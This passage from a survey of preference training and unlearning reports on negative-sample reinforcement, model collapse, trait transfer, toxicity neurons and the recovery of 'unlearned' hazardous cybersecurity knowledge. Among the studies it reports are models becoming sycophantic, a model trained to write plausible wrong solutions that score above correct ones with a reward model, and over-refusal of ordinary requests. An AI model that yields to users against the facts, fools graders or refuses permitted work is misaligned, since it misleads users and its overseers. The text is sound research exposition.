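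Qwen3 32B was generally stronger than Olmo 3, so this case is closer to that of ALMA, where the targets were good but imitating them had stopped helping.

Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, found a similar pattern when weaker models wrote the training text. SFT on a 7-billion-parameter model's reasoning harmed their 8-billion-parameter student. But DPO that preferred this reasoning to a 3-billion-parameter model's helped about as much as DPO that preferred DeepSeek-R1's correct solutions to its incorrect ones.

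The recipe may need changes to work on another model. Instella-MoE's developers reused Olmo 3's reasoning pairs to train their model, which sends each token through only some of its sub-networks. According to the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), DPO left the model less accurate than SFT had until the developers switched off the mechanisms that spread work evenly across the sub-networks. A conventional model trained the same way didn't have this problem.

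### When style gives the label away

If one model writes all the preferred responses and another writes all the dispreferred ones, training can succeed on its own terms by learning to tell the two writers apart. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, calculated how much a single habit gives away. If a feature such as bullet points appears in a share $p_c$ of the preferred writer's responses and $p_r$ of the other's, a guess based on that feature alone picks the preferred response with accuracy

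$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

If one writer uses bullet points in 80% of responses and another in 30%, guessing which of them wrote a response from bullet points alone is right 75% of the time, however much data there is. In Curci and colleagues' data, the larger model wrote the longer response in over 80% of the Qwen and Gemma pairs. For answers to school mathematics problems, a simple classifier using only formatting separated one pair of writers perfectly.

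They then compared single-pair data with the preference data used to train OLMo 2, in which a model had judged responses from a varied pool. The OLMo 2 data raised a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model's average score by 4.8 points, while the single pairs lowered it by 0.1 on average. Training on single pairs produced a larger gap between preferred and dispreferred responses, as the loss is designed to do, but did not improve the model's answers.

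This contradicts Geng and colleagues, who matched the performance of judged data on both Tülu 3 and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. The two teams used different students and different pairs of writers, so either result may be specific to its setting. Olmo 3's developers combined delta-learning pairs with judged ones for their ordinary chat model.

### Model feedback on summaries

Data graded by a judge model reflects that model's preferences. Song, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Summarize from LLM-generated Feedback*, tested how much this matters in summarisation. They had 13 models summarise 14,000 documents, including news, medical papers and meetings, and used Llama 3 to grade the summaries in four ways. The most detailed method checked whether each sentence was accurate and whether the summary included each key fact from the document. They then made preference pairs from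 high- and low-scoring summaries of the same document.

The researchers trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on these pairs with DPO. For comparison, they ran SFT on the datasets' human summaries and on the highest-scoring model summary of each document. Abstractiveness in the table measures how much a summary uses new wording instead of copying.

| Training | Faithfulness | Completeness | Conciseness | Abstractiveness |
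|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.864 | 0.583 | 0.450 | 0.696 |
| SFT on human summaries | 0.774 | 0.496 | 0.666 | 0.516 |
| SFT on best model summaries | 0.894 | 0.551 | 0.572 | 0.588 |
| DPO with detailed feedback | 0.931 | 0.614 | 0.659 | 0.691 |

Model summaries were better targets than the human ones on everything except conciseness, which supports the survey's premise, at least for dataset text. But imitating even the best of them barely changed the overall average, and DPO did much more. These scores come from nearly the same grading method used to choose the pairs, so the human evaluation is more convincing, although annotators assessed only 70 summaries per system. They gave the DPO model an average of 0.879 on the first three measures, compared with 0.774 before training and 0.801 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 without this training.

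The judge's grading method made a large difference. When the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 gave each summary one overall score, modern chat models wrote 94% of the preferred summaries, and older summarisers such as BART wrote 74% of the dispreferred ones. With detailed checks, these shares fell to 81% and 31%, and the scores agreed better with human ratings. With single scores, the judge had therefore rejected many good summaries by older models. DPO trained on the single scores reached only 0.820 in the human evaluation.

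Researchers worry in particular about self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own text. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 was one of the 13 summarisers, so it graded its own work. But Song and colleagues report its choices only by type of model, so readers can't separate a preference for its own summaries from one for chat models in general. Curci and colleagues cite earlier work in which similarity between judge and writer affected the verdict, as did length and formatting. A judge's preferences have less influence when it is asked whether a particular fact is present than when it is asked for a score out of five.

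### Model collapse

Repeated training on model output carries a different danger, which Shumailov and colleagues (2024) made widely known as model collapse. When each generation trains only on the output of the one before, errors build up and rare material disappears. Suppose a phrase appears in 1% of texts, and a new model learns from 100 texts written by the last one. There is a 37% chance that none of them contains the phrase, in which case later generations cannot recover it.

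Much depends on whether developers throw the original data away. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) reports that collapse no longer occurs when model-written data accumulates alongside the real data instead of replacing it. A simple case shows why. Suppose each generation estimates an average from $n$ samples, and the next generation's samples scatter around that estimate with variance $\sigma^2$. If new samples replace old ones, every generation adds an error of the same size, and after ten generations the variance of the estimate is $10\sigma^2/n$. If all samples are kept, the $k$th batch makes up only $1/k$ of the data, and the variance is

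$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left(1 + \frac{1}{2^2} + \frac{1}{3^2} + \cdots\right)$$

This sum never exceeds $\pi^2/6$, or about 1.64, however many generations follow. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) extends the result to other statistical models.

*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) appears to reach the opposite conclusion, that collapse generally persists when real and synthetic data are mixed unless the synthetic share shrinks to zero. However, it addresses a different question, holding the total amount of data fixed and comparing a model trained on the mixture with one trained on real data alone. The model trained on the mixture does persistently worse, but without the runaway decline seen in the replacement experiments. *Position* (2025) argues that much of the dispute comes from such differences in what researchers mean by collapse. *Strong Model Collapse* also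 counts any data that departs from the true distribution as synthetic, which would include careless human translations. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) still advises keeping a high proportion of real data.

One round of CPO or D2O differs greatly from this kind of loop, because the starting model has learned from a vast amount of human text. The risk grows if a team uses each new model's output as the only target for the next. SPIN also runs in rounds, but every round uses the same original answers as targets, and its scores kept rising. Training on human-written targets can also reduce variety. In Song and colleagues' experiment, SFT on human summaries reduced abstractiveness more than SFT on model summaries did.

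### Traits that pass through neutral text

Careful filtering can remove bad answers, but some traits may pass to a new model through answers that look harmless. Cloud and colleagues (2025) called this subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that they prompted a model to be obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. A second model, trained only on the numbers, sometimes acquired the obsession. The effect appeared reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and also in a small Qwen model. Cloud and colleagues found that it mostly disappeared when the two models came from different base models.

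The 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training small added matrices and leaving the original weights unchanged. If that is right, full fine-tuning would avoid the problem. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so it is hard to know whether LoRA explains the GPT results.

Preference pairs can transfer traits between unrelated models. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, asked models factual questions that they could answer correctly, then had the user object. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 chat model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO. The rate was 35% after training on the delta-learning pairs alone, and 0.6% with those pairs reversed.

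The preference pairs contained no examples of a model abandoning a correct answer when a user objected. Only 4% of the dataset involved more than one turn, and in the 11 cases where a user corrected a fact, the model had not given a correct answer beforehand. But Qwen3 32B, which wrote the preferred responses, gives in to objections 22.5 times as often as Qwen3 0.6B, which wrote the rejected ones. Across 15 pairs of teachers, the logarithm of the ratio between the two teachers' rates of giving in accounted for about three quarters of the variation in the students' sycophancy. This is roughly consistent with the formula for the ideal DPO update, which amplifies whatever distinguishes the two teachers.

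SFT on the preferred responses produced less than half of DPO's increase, while six other contrastive losses were at least as harmful as DPO. This is a problem for negative preference optimisation because the contrast that makes a bad answer informative also teaches the model to avoid the good habits of the answer's writer, in this case sticking to its position. Removing up to 60,000 suspicious examples made little difference, so the signal seems to be spread thinly over the whole dataset.

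### Where the target comes from

When the model in training writes both responses, differences in style between writers can't reveal which response is preferred. All the new information comes from the selection rule, so a biased judge or metric does the most harm here, and repeated rounds without outside data could narrow the range of the model's outputs. Subliminal transfer is also possible, since the writer and the student share the same weights. In D2O, the same model writes the anchors under a moral instruction, a set-up very like the cat experiment. Training on these anchors might pass on effects of the instruction that aren't visible in their wording, such as extra caution, although nobody has tested this.

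Responses written by a stronger model contain knowledge that the student lacks, which makes collapse a smaller concern. The student also picks up the stronger model's habits, especially when training contrasts those responses with ones from a single weak model. Developers would have to measure traits such as sycophancy in both models before training, because reading the responses won't reveal them.

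Drawing pairs from a filtered pool dilutes the habits of any one model. Curci and colleagues drew pairs from nine models, ranked only by benchmark results. The average score was higher than with a single pair of models for three of the four students, but it remained well below the score with judged data. Blank and colleagues found that Olmo 3's judged pairs, from a pool of 23 models, caused less than half the rise in sycophancy that the full dataset did. Some increase remained because better models tend to be more sycophantic, and a judge that selects for quality will choose their responses more often.

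In the survey's recipe, the preferred output is always model-written and the negative is sometimes human-written, so the preference label may come to indicate who wrote the text. A translation model could then lower its loss by writing less like a person. This may partly explain why Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues got poor results translating from English whenever the preferred translations all came from one source.

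## Whether penalising wrong answers improves reasoning

In reasoning tasks, nobody has to choose a good response as a training target. The model generates every response itself, and a program marks each one by comparing its final answer with a known solution or by running its code against tests. Researchers can therefore train a model only on its own wrong responses and see whether it improves.

### Rewards from a checker

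Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In each round the model answers a batch of problems several times, the checker gives each response a reward of +1 or −1, and training raises the average reward. For one prompt, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RLVR}} = -\sum_{\text{correct } y} \pi_\theta(y \mid x) + \sum_{\text{wrong } y} \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained models on each part separately. They call the first part positive sample reinforcement (PSR) and the second negative sample reinforcement (NSR).

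Every response is either correct or wrong, so the total probabilities of correct and wrong responses add up to one. Cutting the total for wrong responses by 0.1 raises the total for correct ones by 0.1, and a model that could try every possible response would get the same update from positive sample reinforcement (PSR) as from negative sample reinforcement (NSR). In practice the model samples about eight responses per problem, so PSR can promote only the correct solutions in that sample, partly at the expense of other correct ones, and NSR can penalise only the sampled errors.

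NSR resembles gradient ascent, but it trains on freshly sampled responses, so the average push against a wrong answer fades as the answer becomes rare. The model writes a wrong answer with probability $p$ a fraction $p$ of the time, and each time the answer gets a push of strength $1 - p$, which makes the average push $p(1 - p)$. Welleck and colleagues' unlikelihood penalty fades in much the same way. Zhu and colleagues also used clipping, a standard safeguard that switches off the penalty on a token once its probability has dropped by 20% since the model wrote the response.

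### Pass@k

Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. Suppose one model always solves half the problems and never solves the rest, while another has a 30% chance of solving each problem on any attempt. The first scores 50% at any $k$, while the second scores 30% with one attempt and about 94% with eight ($1 - 0.7^8$).

To reduce noise, researchers usually draw more samples than they need. If $c$ of $n$ samples are correct, they estimate pass@k for that problem as

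$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

With four samples, one of them correct, the estimate of pass@2 is $1 - 3/6 = 0.5$.

A high score at large $k$ is useful in practice only if something can pick out the correct attempt. The score can also come partly from lucky guesses. Answers in AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the correct answer about 23% of the time.

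### Training on wrong answers alone

Zhu and colleagues trained the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 7,500 training problems in the MATH dataset. They compared PSR and NSR with PPO and GRPO, two standard algorithms that use both correct and wrong responses. PPO trains a second model to predict rewards, and GRPO compares each response with others to the same problem. The table gives pass@k in per cent. AMC is another American competition, and Weighted-REINFORCE is the researchers' own method, which combines PSR and NSR but gives PSR a tenth of its usual weight.

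| Training | MATH, k = 1 | MATH, k = 256 | AIME 2025, k = 1 | AIME 2025, k = 256 | AMC 2023, k = 1 | AMC 2023, k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 | 41.0 | 100.0 |
| PSR | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 | 62.6 | 92.5 |
| NSR | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 | 60.9 | 100.0 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 | 62.0 | 97.5 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 | 61.7 | 97.5 |
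| Weighted-REINFORCE | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 | 62.0 | 97.5 |

NSR raised single-attempt accuracy on MATH by 12.5 points without rewarding correct responses, and came within a point of the best method. PSR also improved single-attempt accuracy, but on MATH it had fallen behind the untrained model by the fourth attempt. The 5.7-point gap between NSR and PSR at $k = 256$ on MATH is better evidence than the AIME figures, because AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points.

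The second model, Qwen3-4B, can answer with or without a long passage of "thinking" first. Zhu and colleagues trained it with thinking off and tested it with up to 64 attempts. On MATH, NSR reached 94.0% at $k = 1$ and 98.0% at $k = 64$, and GRPO reached 93.9% and 98.2%. The untrained model scored 94.5% and 97.8% with thinking on, so the penalties seem to have brought out an ability it already had. PSR did not do this, and it made the model worse on MATH and AMC.

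Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, got similar results on the same mathematical model with a version of GRPO that keeps only the penalties. On AIME 2025, this version scored 9.5% at $k = 1$ and 66.7% at $k = 256$, compared with 9.2% and 46.7% for ordinary GRPO. On MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, it scored slightly lower than ordinary GRPO at $k = 1$ (38.5% against 40.1%) but higher at $k = 256$ (100% against 90.6%). The last comparison means little, because MMLU-Pro is multiple choice and 256 varied guesses will nearly always include the right option.

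### Why penalties can raise accuracy

Zhu and colleagues explain the result by noting that, as in Ren and Sutherland's analysis, a penalty mostly raises the probability of continuations that the model already rates as likely. If a model assigns most of its probability to 12 and 14 and the correct answer is 12, penalising 14 has much the same effect as rewarding 12.

Two other features of NSR protect the model's existing knowledge. NSR only slightly lowers the probability of tokens that are already near 1, such as those required by grammar, even when they appear in a wrong response. It also stops updating the model on a problem once the model solves it every time, because there are no wrong responses left to penalise. Zhu and colleagues contrast NSR with an entropy bonus, a common way to keep outputs varied, which makes confident tokens less likely and implausible ones more likely whether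 or not the answer was right.

*Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* tested part of this account with the endpoint measure it had applied to DPO. With the NPO loss alone, updates moved the model towards its final responses throughout training. In PPO and GRPO, the rewards moved the model towards its final responses and the penalties moved it away, which the paper interprets as keeping other options open. The penalties may therefore have a different effect when rewards are present, and results for NSR alone do not reliably show what they contribute there.

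### When the model has little to fall back on

If a penalty favours whatever answers the model finds plausible, it should do little good when all of those answers are wrong. In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics and, separately, on SynLogic, a set of synthetic logic puzzles. The table shows accuracy in per cent. "Both" is training with DAPO, a refinement of GRPO, and the random rewards ignore whether the answer was right. Operation is a set of problems with newly invented mathematical operators, on which they tested the SynLogic-trained models.

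| Model and test | Untrained | Random rewards | NSR | PSR | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MATH500 | 40.8 | 57.5 | 68.7 | 70.3 | 71.0 |
| Qwen, SynLogic | 1.5 | 10.2 | 1.5 | 24.8 | 42.6 |
| Llama, MATH500 | 32.5 | 26.8 | 36.9 | 35.7 | 38.6 |
| Llama, SynLogic | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 13.0 | 21.0 |
| Llama, Operation | 60.4 | 69.2 | 67.2 | 69.2 | 76.0 |

On mathematics, training only by penalising wrong answers (negative sample reinforcement, or NSR) gave Qwen most of the gain from full training. On SynLogic, NSR improved neither model, while training only by rewarding correct answers (positive sample reinforcement, or PSR) improved both. Wu and colleagues conclude that negative-only training works when the model is already good at the task. Developers can measure that ability beforehand with pass@k.

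Their results only partly fit this rule. They class Llama as weak at mathematics, yet NSR did slightly better than PSR there. They class it as strong on Operation, but NSR improved it less than random rewards did, so the gain may have nothing to do with learning from mistakes. The clearest failures are on SynLogic, where the untrained models solved almost nothing.

A simplified case shows why such a low starting point hurts. Treat each answer as a single token, and suppose the right one has a probability of 0.001. Under PSR, the right answer comes up about once in 1,000 attempts, and its score is then pushed up with a strength of 0.999. NSR pushes it up by 0.001 on each of the other 999 attempts, for the same total. But each of these small pushes comes with a nearly full-strength push against one wrong answer. In a real network, where answers share internal features, the side effects of the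 large pushes could easily outweigh the small ones.

NSR alone can also fail on a model that is already good at the task. Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison on three models in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, PSR and NSR each helped, but less than using both. The strongest of the three by far was a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned long reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, and either method alone damaged its performance. On Qwen3-8B-Base, PSR taught the model to guess answers without working them out. Under NSR it made no steady progress and eventually produced garbled text.

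The length of training may explain some of this. Tang and colleagues trained for 300 steps, and Zhu and colleagues mention that NSR's performance declined noticeably over hundreds of steps unless they kept a small reward for correct responses. Tang and colleagues also weakened the restraint that fresh sampling provides by making 16 updates on each batch of responses before sampling new ones, compared with Zhu and colleagues' four.

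### Penalties on correct steps

GRPO and its relatives compare responses to the same problem by giving each one an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight responses are correct, each correct one gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If six are correct, each wrong one gets −1.73, so the penalty for a wrong response is heaviest on problems that the model usually solves.

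The advantages in a group always sum to zero, as *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) points out, and if every response is wrong they are all zero, so the group provides no training signal. *Don't Waste Mistakes* (2025) reports that with 16 attempts per problem, nearly 45% of groups were entirely wrong early in training and about 35% still were at the end. Its method reweights these failures by the model's confidence so that the model can learn from them. *NGRPO* (2025) also targets such groups, and Zhu and colleagues' version of NSR penalises every response in them. Wu and colleagues built their version on DAPO, which discards these groups, so it probably got no signal from them, and they say such groups were common early in SynLogic training. Their result is therefore not an exact test of Zhu and colleagues' method.

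Mixed groups have a different problem, because a wrong response can be mostly right. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (Deng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of counting the odd primes below 30. One response lists the ten primes correctly, but drops 29 at the last step and answers 8 instead of 9. GRPO penalises the whole response, including the correct list.

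Deng and colleagues measured how penalising wrong responses affects the probability of correct ones. They made a single GRPO update on one problem at a time, starting from the same model each time. On some problems the correct responses gained very little probability or even lost some, especially when the wrong responses were nearly right. Likelihood displacement therefore also occurs in a method that samples every response from the current model. Removing the penalties usually made the correct responses gain much more.

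Removing the penalties for wrong answers from a full training run still lowered the average score. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 41.1% on five mathematics tests with GRPO and 39.8% with only the half of GRPO that rewards correct answers. Weakening the penalty on tokens whose internal representations resembled those in correct responses raised the average to 41.9%. These gaps are small, given that a single problem on AIME 2024, one of the five tests, moves the average by 0.7 points. A 3-billion-parameter model gained more from the weaker penalty, rising from 33.9% to 36.3%.

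The same difficulty appears when models use tools. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) finds that penalising a search agent's wrong responses does the most harm when those responses resemble correct ones or when the model assigned them a low probability.

### Weighting rewards and penalties

Since rewarding correct answers and penalising wrong ones both seem necessary, several teams have looked for a better balance between them. Weighted-REINFORCE, which gives rewards a weight of 0.1, matched or beat the other methods at most values of $k$. Tang and colleagues tried several ratios on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and got the best results when rewards had half the weight of penalties.

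The two reward weights, 0.1 and 0.5, have similar effects. Zhu and colleagues used a reward of +1 and a penalty of −1, so when a model gets 75% of its answers right, total rewards outweigh total penalties by 3:1, and a reward weight of 0.1 reduces this ratio to 0.3:1. DAPO's rewards and penalties already balance within each group, so halving the rewards gives a ratio of 0.5:1. Both teams kept rewards but ended up with penalties outweighing them by a factor of roughly two or three.

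Tang and colleagues then adjusted the weights token by token with A3PO, which strengthens the reward on low-probability tokens in correct responses and the penalty on high-probability tokens in wrong ones. Both changes keep the model exploring and fade as training goes on. On Qwen3-8B-Base, the average over five reasoning tests was 44.1% with DAPO, 45.3% with Weighted-REINFORCE and 48.7% with A3PO. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* also reports gains from changing the weight of penalties during training. One of its versions of GRPO increases the penalties as the model solves more problems on every attempt, which is when the model has the least left to learn from rewards.

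### Plausible wrong reasoning

Models may also learn more from some wrong answers than from others. Deleting and swapping words produced poor negatives for translation, and Di, Han and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument about reasoning in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to write solutions that look sound but end in the wrong answer.

The training used GRPO with a reversed reward that favoured wrong answers. A response in the wrong format scored −1, which stopped the model from collecting the reward for a wrong answer by leaving the answer out. A correct answer received only a small reward for the quality of its reasoning. A wrong answer received 1 point plus two bonuses, one from a reward model trained to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones and one from a language model that judged the reasoning. In one example, the reward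 model gave a wrong solution from the trained model 3.34, slightly more than the correct solution's 3.21, while an ordinary wrong answer got −3.13.

Di and colleagues used these solutions as the dispreferred responses in DPO, with the target model's own correct solutions as the preferred ones. The experiment therefore tests the effect of better negatives rather than the effect of training on negatives alone. All three target models had already been trained with GRPO. The table shows averages over seven tests, recalculated because the paper divides the sum of the seven scores by eight.

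| Target model | After GRPO | DPO with ordinary wrong answers | DPO with plausible wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.1 | 44.4 | 45.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36.7 | 32.3 | 37.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.0 | 27.4 | 28.3 |

Penalising plausible errors worked better than penalising ordinary ones on all three models, which supports the paper's main claim. But it improved on GRPO by only 0.3 to 0.6 points, far less than the 2.03% improvement in the abstract. Penalising ordinary errors had a larger effect, making all three models worse.

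An AI annotator found that the ordinary errors were mostly faults of logic, while the plausible solutions more often applied a false fact or theorem within a coherent argument. This may explain why the plausible solutions did not cause the trouble that Deng and colleagues saw with nearly correct responses. When a good solution ends in a careless slip, the penalty falls mostly on good steps, whereas a false theorem is a specific error to penalise. Nobody has directly compared the effects of penalising these two kinds of error.

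### When no program can check the answer

A mathematics checker penalises garbled text because it contains no correct answer. Qwen3-8B-Base still ended up producing garbled text under these penalties. A safety label offers even less protection, because gibberish isn't harmful and so wouldn't be penalised. Training on safety penalties alone would need a separate check that the answers still make sense.

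Without a checker, training often treats a response as wrong only because it scored worse than the others. Reward model scores have no natural zero, and Zhu and colleagues note that subtracting a batch's average can turn a good response into a negative example. If four helpful answers score 7, 8, 9 and 10, training penalises the ones scoring 7 and 8. Razin and colleagues' models lost their refusals in a similar way, when training penalised the second-best refusal. Conversely, *CoRPO* (2025) shows that when a judge model gives partial credit, GRPO can reward a failed answer for beating an even worse group.

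Some methods treat the model's most common answer as correct. *TTPO* (2026) penalises responses that disagree with it, but only on the half of the tokens most likely to be responsible for the disagreement, mainly improbable tokens chosen where the model was otherwise confident. If five of eight responses share a mistake and the other three are correct, the method penalises the correct ones. An aligned model faces the same risk when its judge misses the same errors it does.

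The dependence on prior ability probably carries over to training models against complying with harmful requests. Alpaca, which often complied with such requests, improved much less with penalties alone than with D2O. Developers can check a model's prior ability before training by sampling several responses to each prompt and counting how often it already behaves well.

Some evidence also suggests that penalties help a chat model without pointing it to better answers. In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, removing DPO's penalty early in training lowered the model's win rate, even though at that stage the penalty was pushing the model away from the responses it gave at the end of training. The variety that penalties preserve is useful in mathematics, where extra attempts give the checker more answers to choose from. It is riskier in alignment, because someone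 who sends a harmful request 256 times needs only one harmful reply.

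## Whether a penalised behaviour is removed or only suppressed

DPO, NPO and related losses all act on the probability of a response. When that probability is low, the model may have lost the ability to write the response, or it may still be able to but rarely do so. Researchers often can't distinguish these cases with ordinary test questions, so they look inside the model or test it in situations unlike its training.

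### Inside a model trained against toxic text

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, traced what DPO changed in GPT-2 medium, an old model with 355 million parameters. The model has 24 layers, which pass along a list of 1,024 numbers called the residual stream. Each layer contains 4,096 neurons that read the stream, $x$, and add something to it:

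$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i g(k_i \cdot x)\, v_i$$

The key vector $k_i$ determines which inputs make neuron $i$ fire, and the value vector $v_i$ is what the neuron adds when it fires. The function $g$ leaves large positive inputs almost unchanged and turns negative ones into values at or just below zero.

The researchers looked for the neurons behind toxic text by training a simple classifier to recognise toxic comments from the model's last layer. The classifier was right 94% of the time and gave them a direction for toxicity in the residual stream. They picked the 128 neurons whose value vectors most closely matched that direction. These vectors mostly promoted insults and obscenities. Subtracting a scaled copy of one of them from the residual stream cut the model's toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305 on 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke extreme replies.

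GPT-2 generated both responses in each preference pair used for DPO. The preferred response was its ordinary continuation of a Wikipedia sentence, and the dispreferred response was a continuation steered towards toxicity with the classifier. Training lowered the toxicity score to 0.208 and made the model only slightly worse at predicting ordinary text.

The toxic neurons were still there after training, but they fired less. Their key and value vectors had hardly changed, and neither had any other weight in the model. Tiny changes in earlier layers had added up to a shift in the residual stream, which Lee and colleagues call an offset, so the stream matched the toxic neurons' key vectors less closely.

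The value vectors in those earlier layers had mostly moved in the opposite direction to the offset. These changes still contributed to the offset because most neurons are inactive on any given text, and an inactive neuron in GPT-2 has a slightly negative activation. If the activation is −0.1 and training moves the value vector by −0.01 in some direction, the neuron adds +0.001 in that direction. A thousand such neurons add 1, even though each has changed only slightly.

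Lee and colleagues amplified the keys of seven toxic neurons in the model trained with DPO. The toxicity score rose to 0.458, about the same as before DPO, with no loss of fluency. This shows that DPO had left the model's ability to produce toxic text in place and trained the model to bypass it.

The experiment doesn't show that the penalty was responsible, because DPO also raises the probability of a preferred response. Lee and colleagues suspect that the changes were small because DPO discourages drift from the reference model. They also cite earlier work in which ordinary fine-tuning on synthetic tasks left old abilities intact beneath a thin "wrapper" in the late layers, even without that restraint. Shallow change therefore seems common in fine-tuning generally.

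### A revised account of the neurons

The finding that the toxic neurons survive has held up better than the explanation of how DPO made the model less toxic. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) repeated the training on GPT-2 and three larger models. They then set chosen neurons in each pre-DPO model to their average activation after DPO, leaving the rest unchanged. If lower activation of the toxic neurons explained the improvement, changing only those neurons should have reproduced most of it. The toxicity scores in the table come from a different classifier from the one Lee and colleagues used.

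| Model | Untrained | After DPO | Only the 256 most toxic neurons changed | Four groups of neurons changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 |

The most toxic neurons accounted for 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 and about 3% in Llama. The rest came from small shifts spread over the whole network. Neurons that write in the toxic direction became less active, and those that write in the opposite direction became more active. Yang and colleagues sorted these neurons into four groups by the direction they write in and whether their activation was positive or negative before training.

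Changing all four groups of neurons reproduced 85% of DPO's effect in Llama, 94% in Gemma, and more than 100% in the other two models. The figure can exceed 100% because the four groups include only neurons whose changes reduced toxicity. DPO also changed between 42% and 48% of neurons in ways that increased toxicity, which offset part of the reduction.

This doesn't contradict the experiment with seven amplified neurons. Multiplying their keys by ten does far more than undo DPO's effect on them, so the experiment shows that those neurons can still produce toxic text, but not that DPO worked by quietening them. The value vectors barely changed in the larger models either. Yang and colleagues could match or beat DPO's toxicity scores by adjusting activations while the model ran, without changing any weights, though the model's continuations then matched real Wikipedia text less closely.

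### Knowledge that unlearning leaves behind

Unlearning is a more direct test of penalties, since the NPO loss has no preferred response. TOFU's forget quality metric can't show whether facts were removed or only suppressed, because it compares only the probabilities of answers. A model can match one retrained without the facts on that measure and still store them.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared the neurons of an original model with those of publicly available versions trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. They tested for this knowledge with the cybersecurity part of WMDP and concluded that most of the unlearning methods appear to hide it rather than remove it.

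A Chinese news report on the work, 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), gives some of the figures. On the usual multiple-choice test, where a model picks A, B, C or D, some unlearned models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. The researchers then dropped the letters and compared the probabilities each model gave to the text of the four answers. Of 23 models, 14 still gave the right answer the highest probability on most of the questions they had got right before unlearning.

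That alone does not prove that a particular fact survived, since a model can sometimes recognise the right answer from general knowledge or from the question's wording. An intervention gives firmer evidence. In several of the models, returning a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their earlier state made some of the suppressed answers rank first again. So few neurons could hardly have restored facts that the rest of the network had lost. The method requires access to the original model, so it is useful for diagnosis but offers little to an attacker.

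The methods hid the knowledge in different ways. According to 新智元, models trained with gradient ascent, the NPO loss or SimNPO still seemed to form the answer in their middle layers, and the last layers then suppressed it. With other methods, text about cybersecurity triggered a disturbance that scrambled the model's internal computation. These methods got the lowest scores on the multiple-choice test, so they appeared to unlearn the most even though they leave the facts in place.

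A block near the output may also be why Ataee and Triantafillou's NPO-trained model could still answer many WMDP questions when it could no longer predict ordinary text on the same subjects.

Penalties may fail to remove a fact partly because of how models store facts. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. The NPO loss depends only on the model's output probabilities, so it doesn't require all of those neurons to change. Once the answer has become improbable, by whatever route, the loss produces only a small gradient for further change.

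Brief further training can often restore knowledge that a model appeared to have unlearned, and other forms of questioning can also bring it out. Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) describes a model that appeared in standard tests to have forgotten specific information, but still produced it when the researchers altered the questions and prompted it more strategically. A developer who tests only with the questions used in training will therefore overestimate what a penalty has achieved.

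### Refusing too much

Penalising a behaviour can also change how a model responds to requests the penalty was not meant to cover. A model trained against harmful answers may refuse to explain how to "kill" a frozen computer program because the question resembles a violent one. Researchers call this over-refusal.

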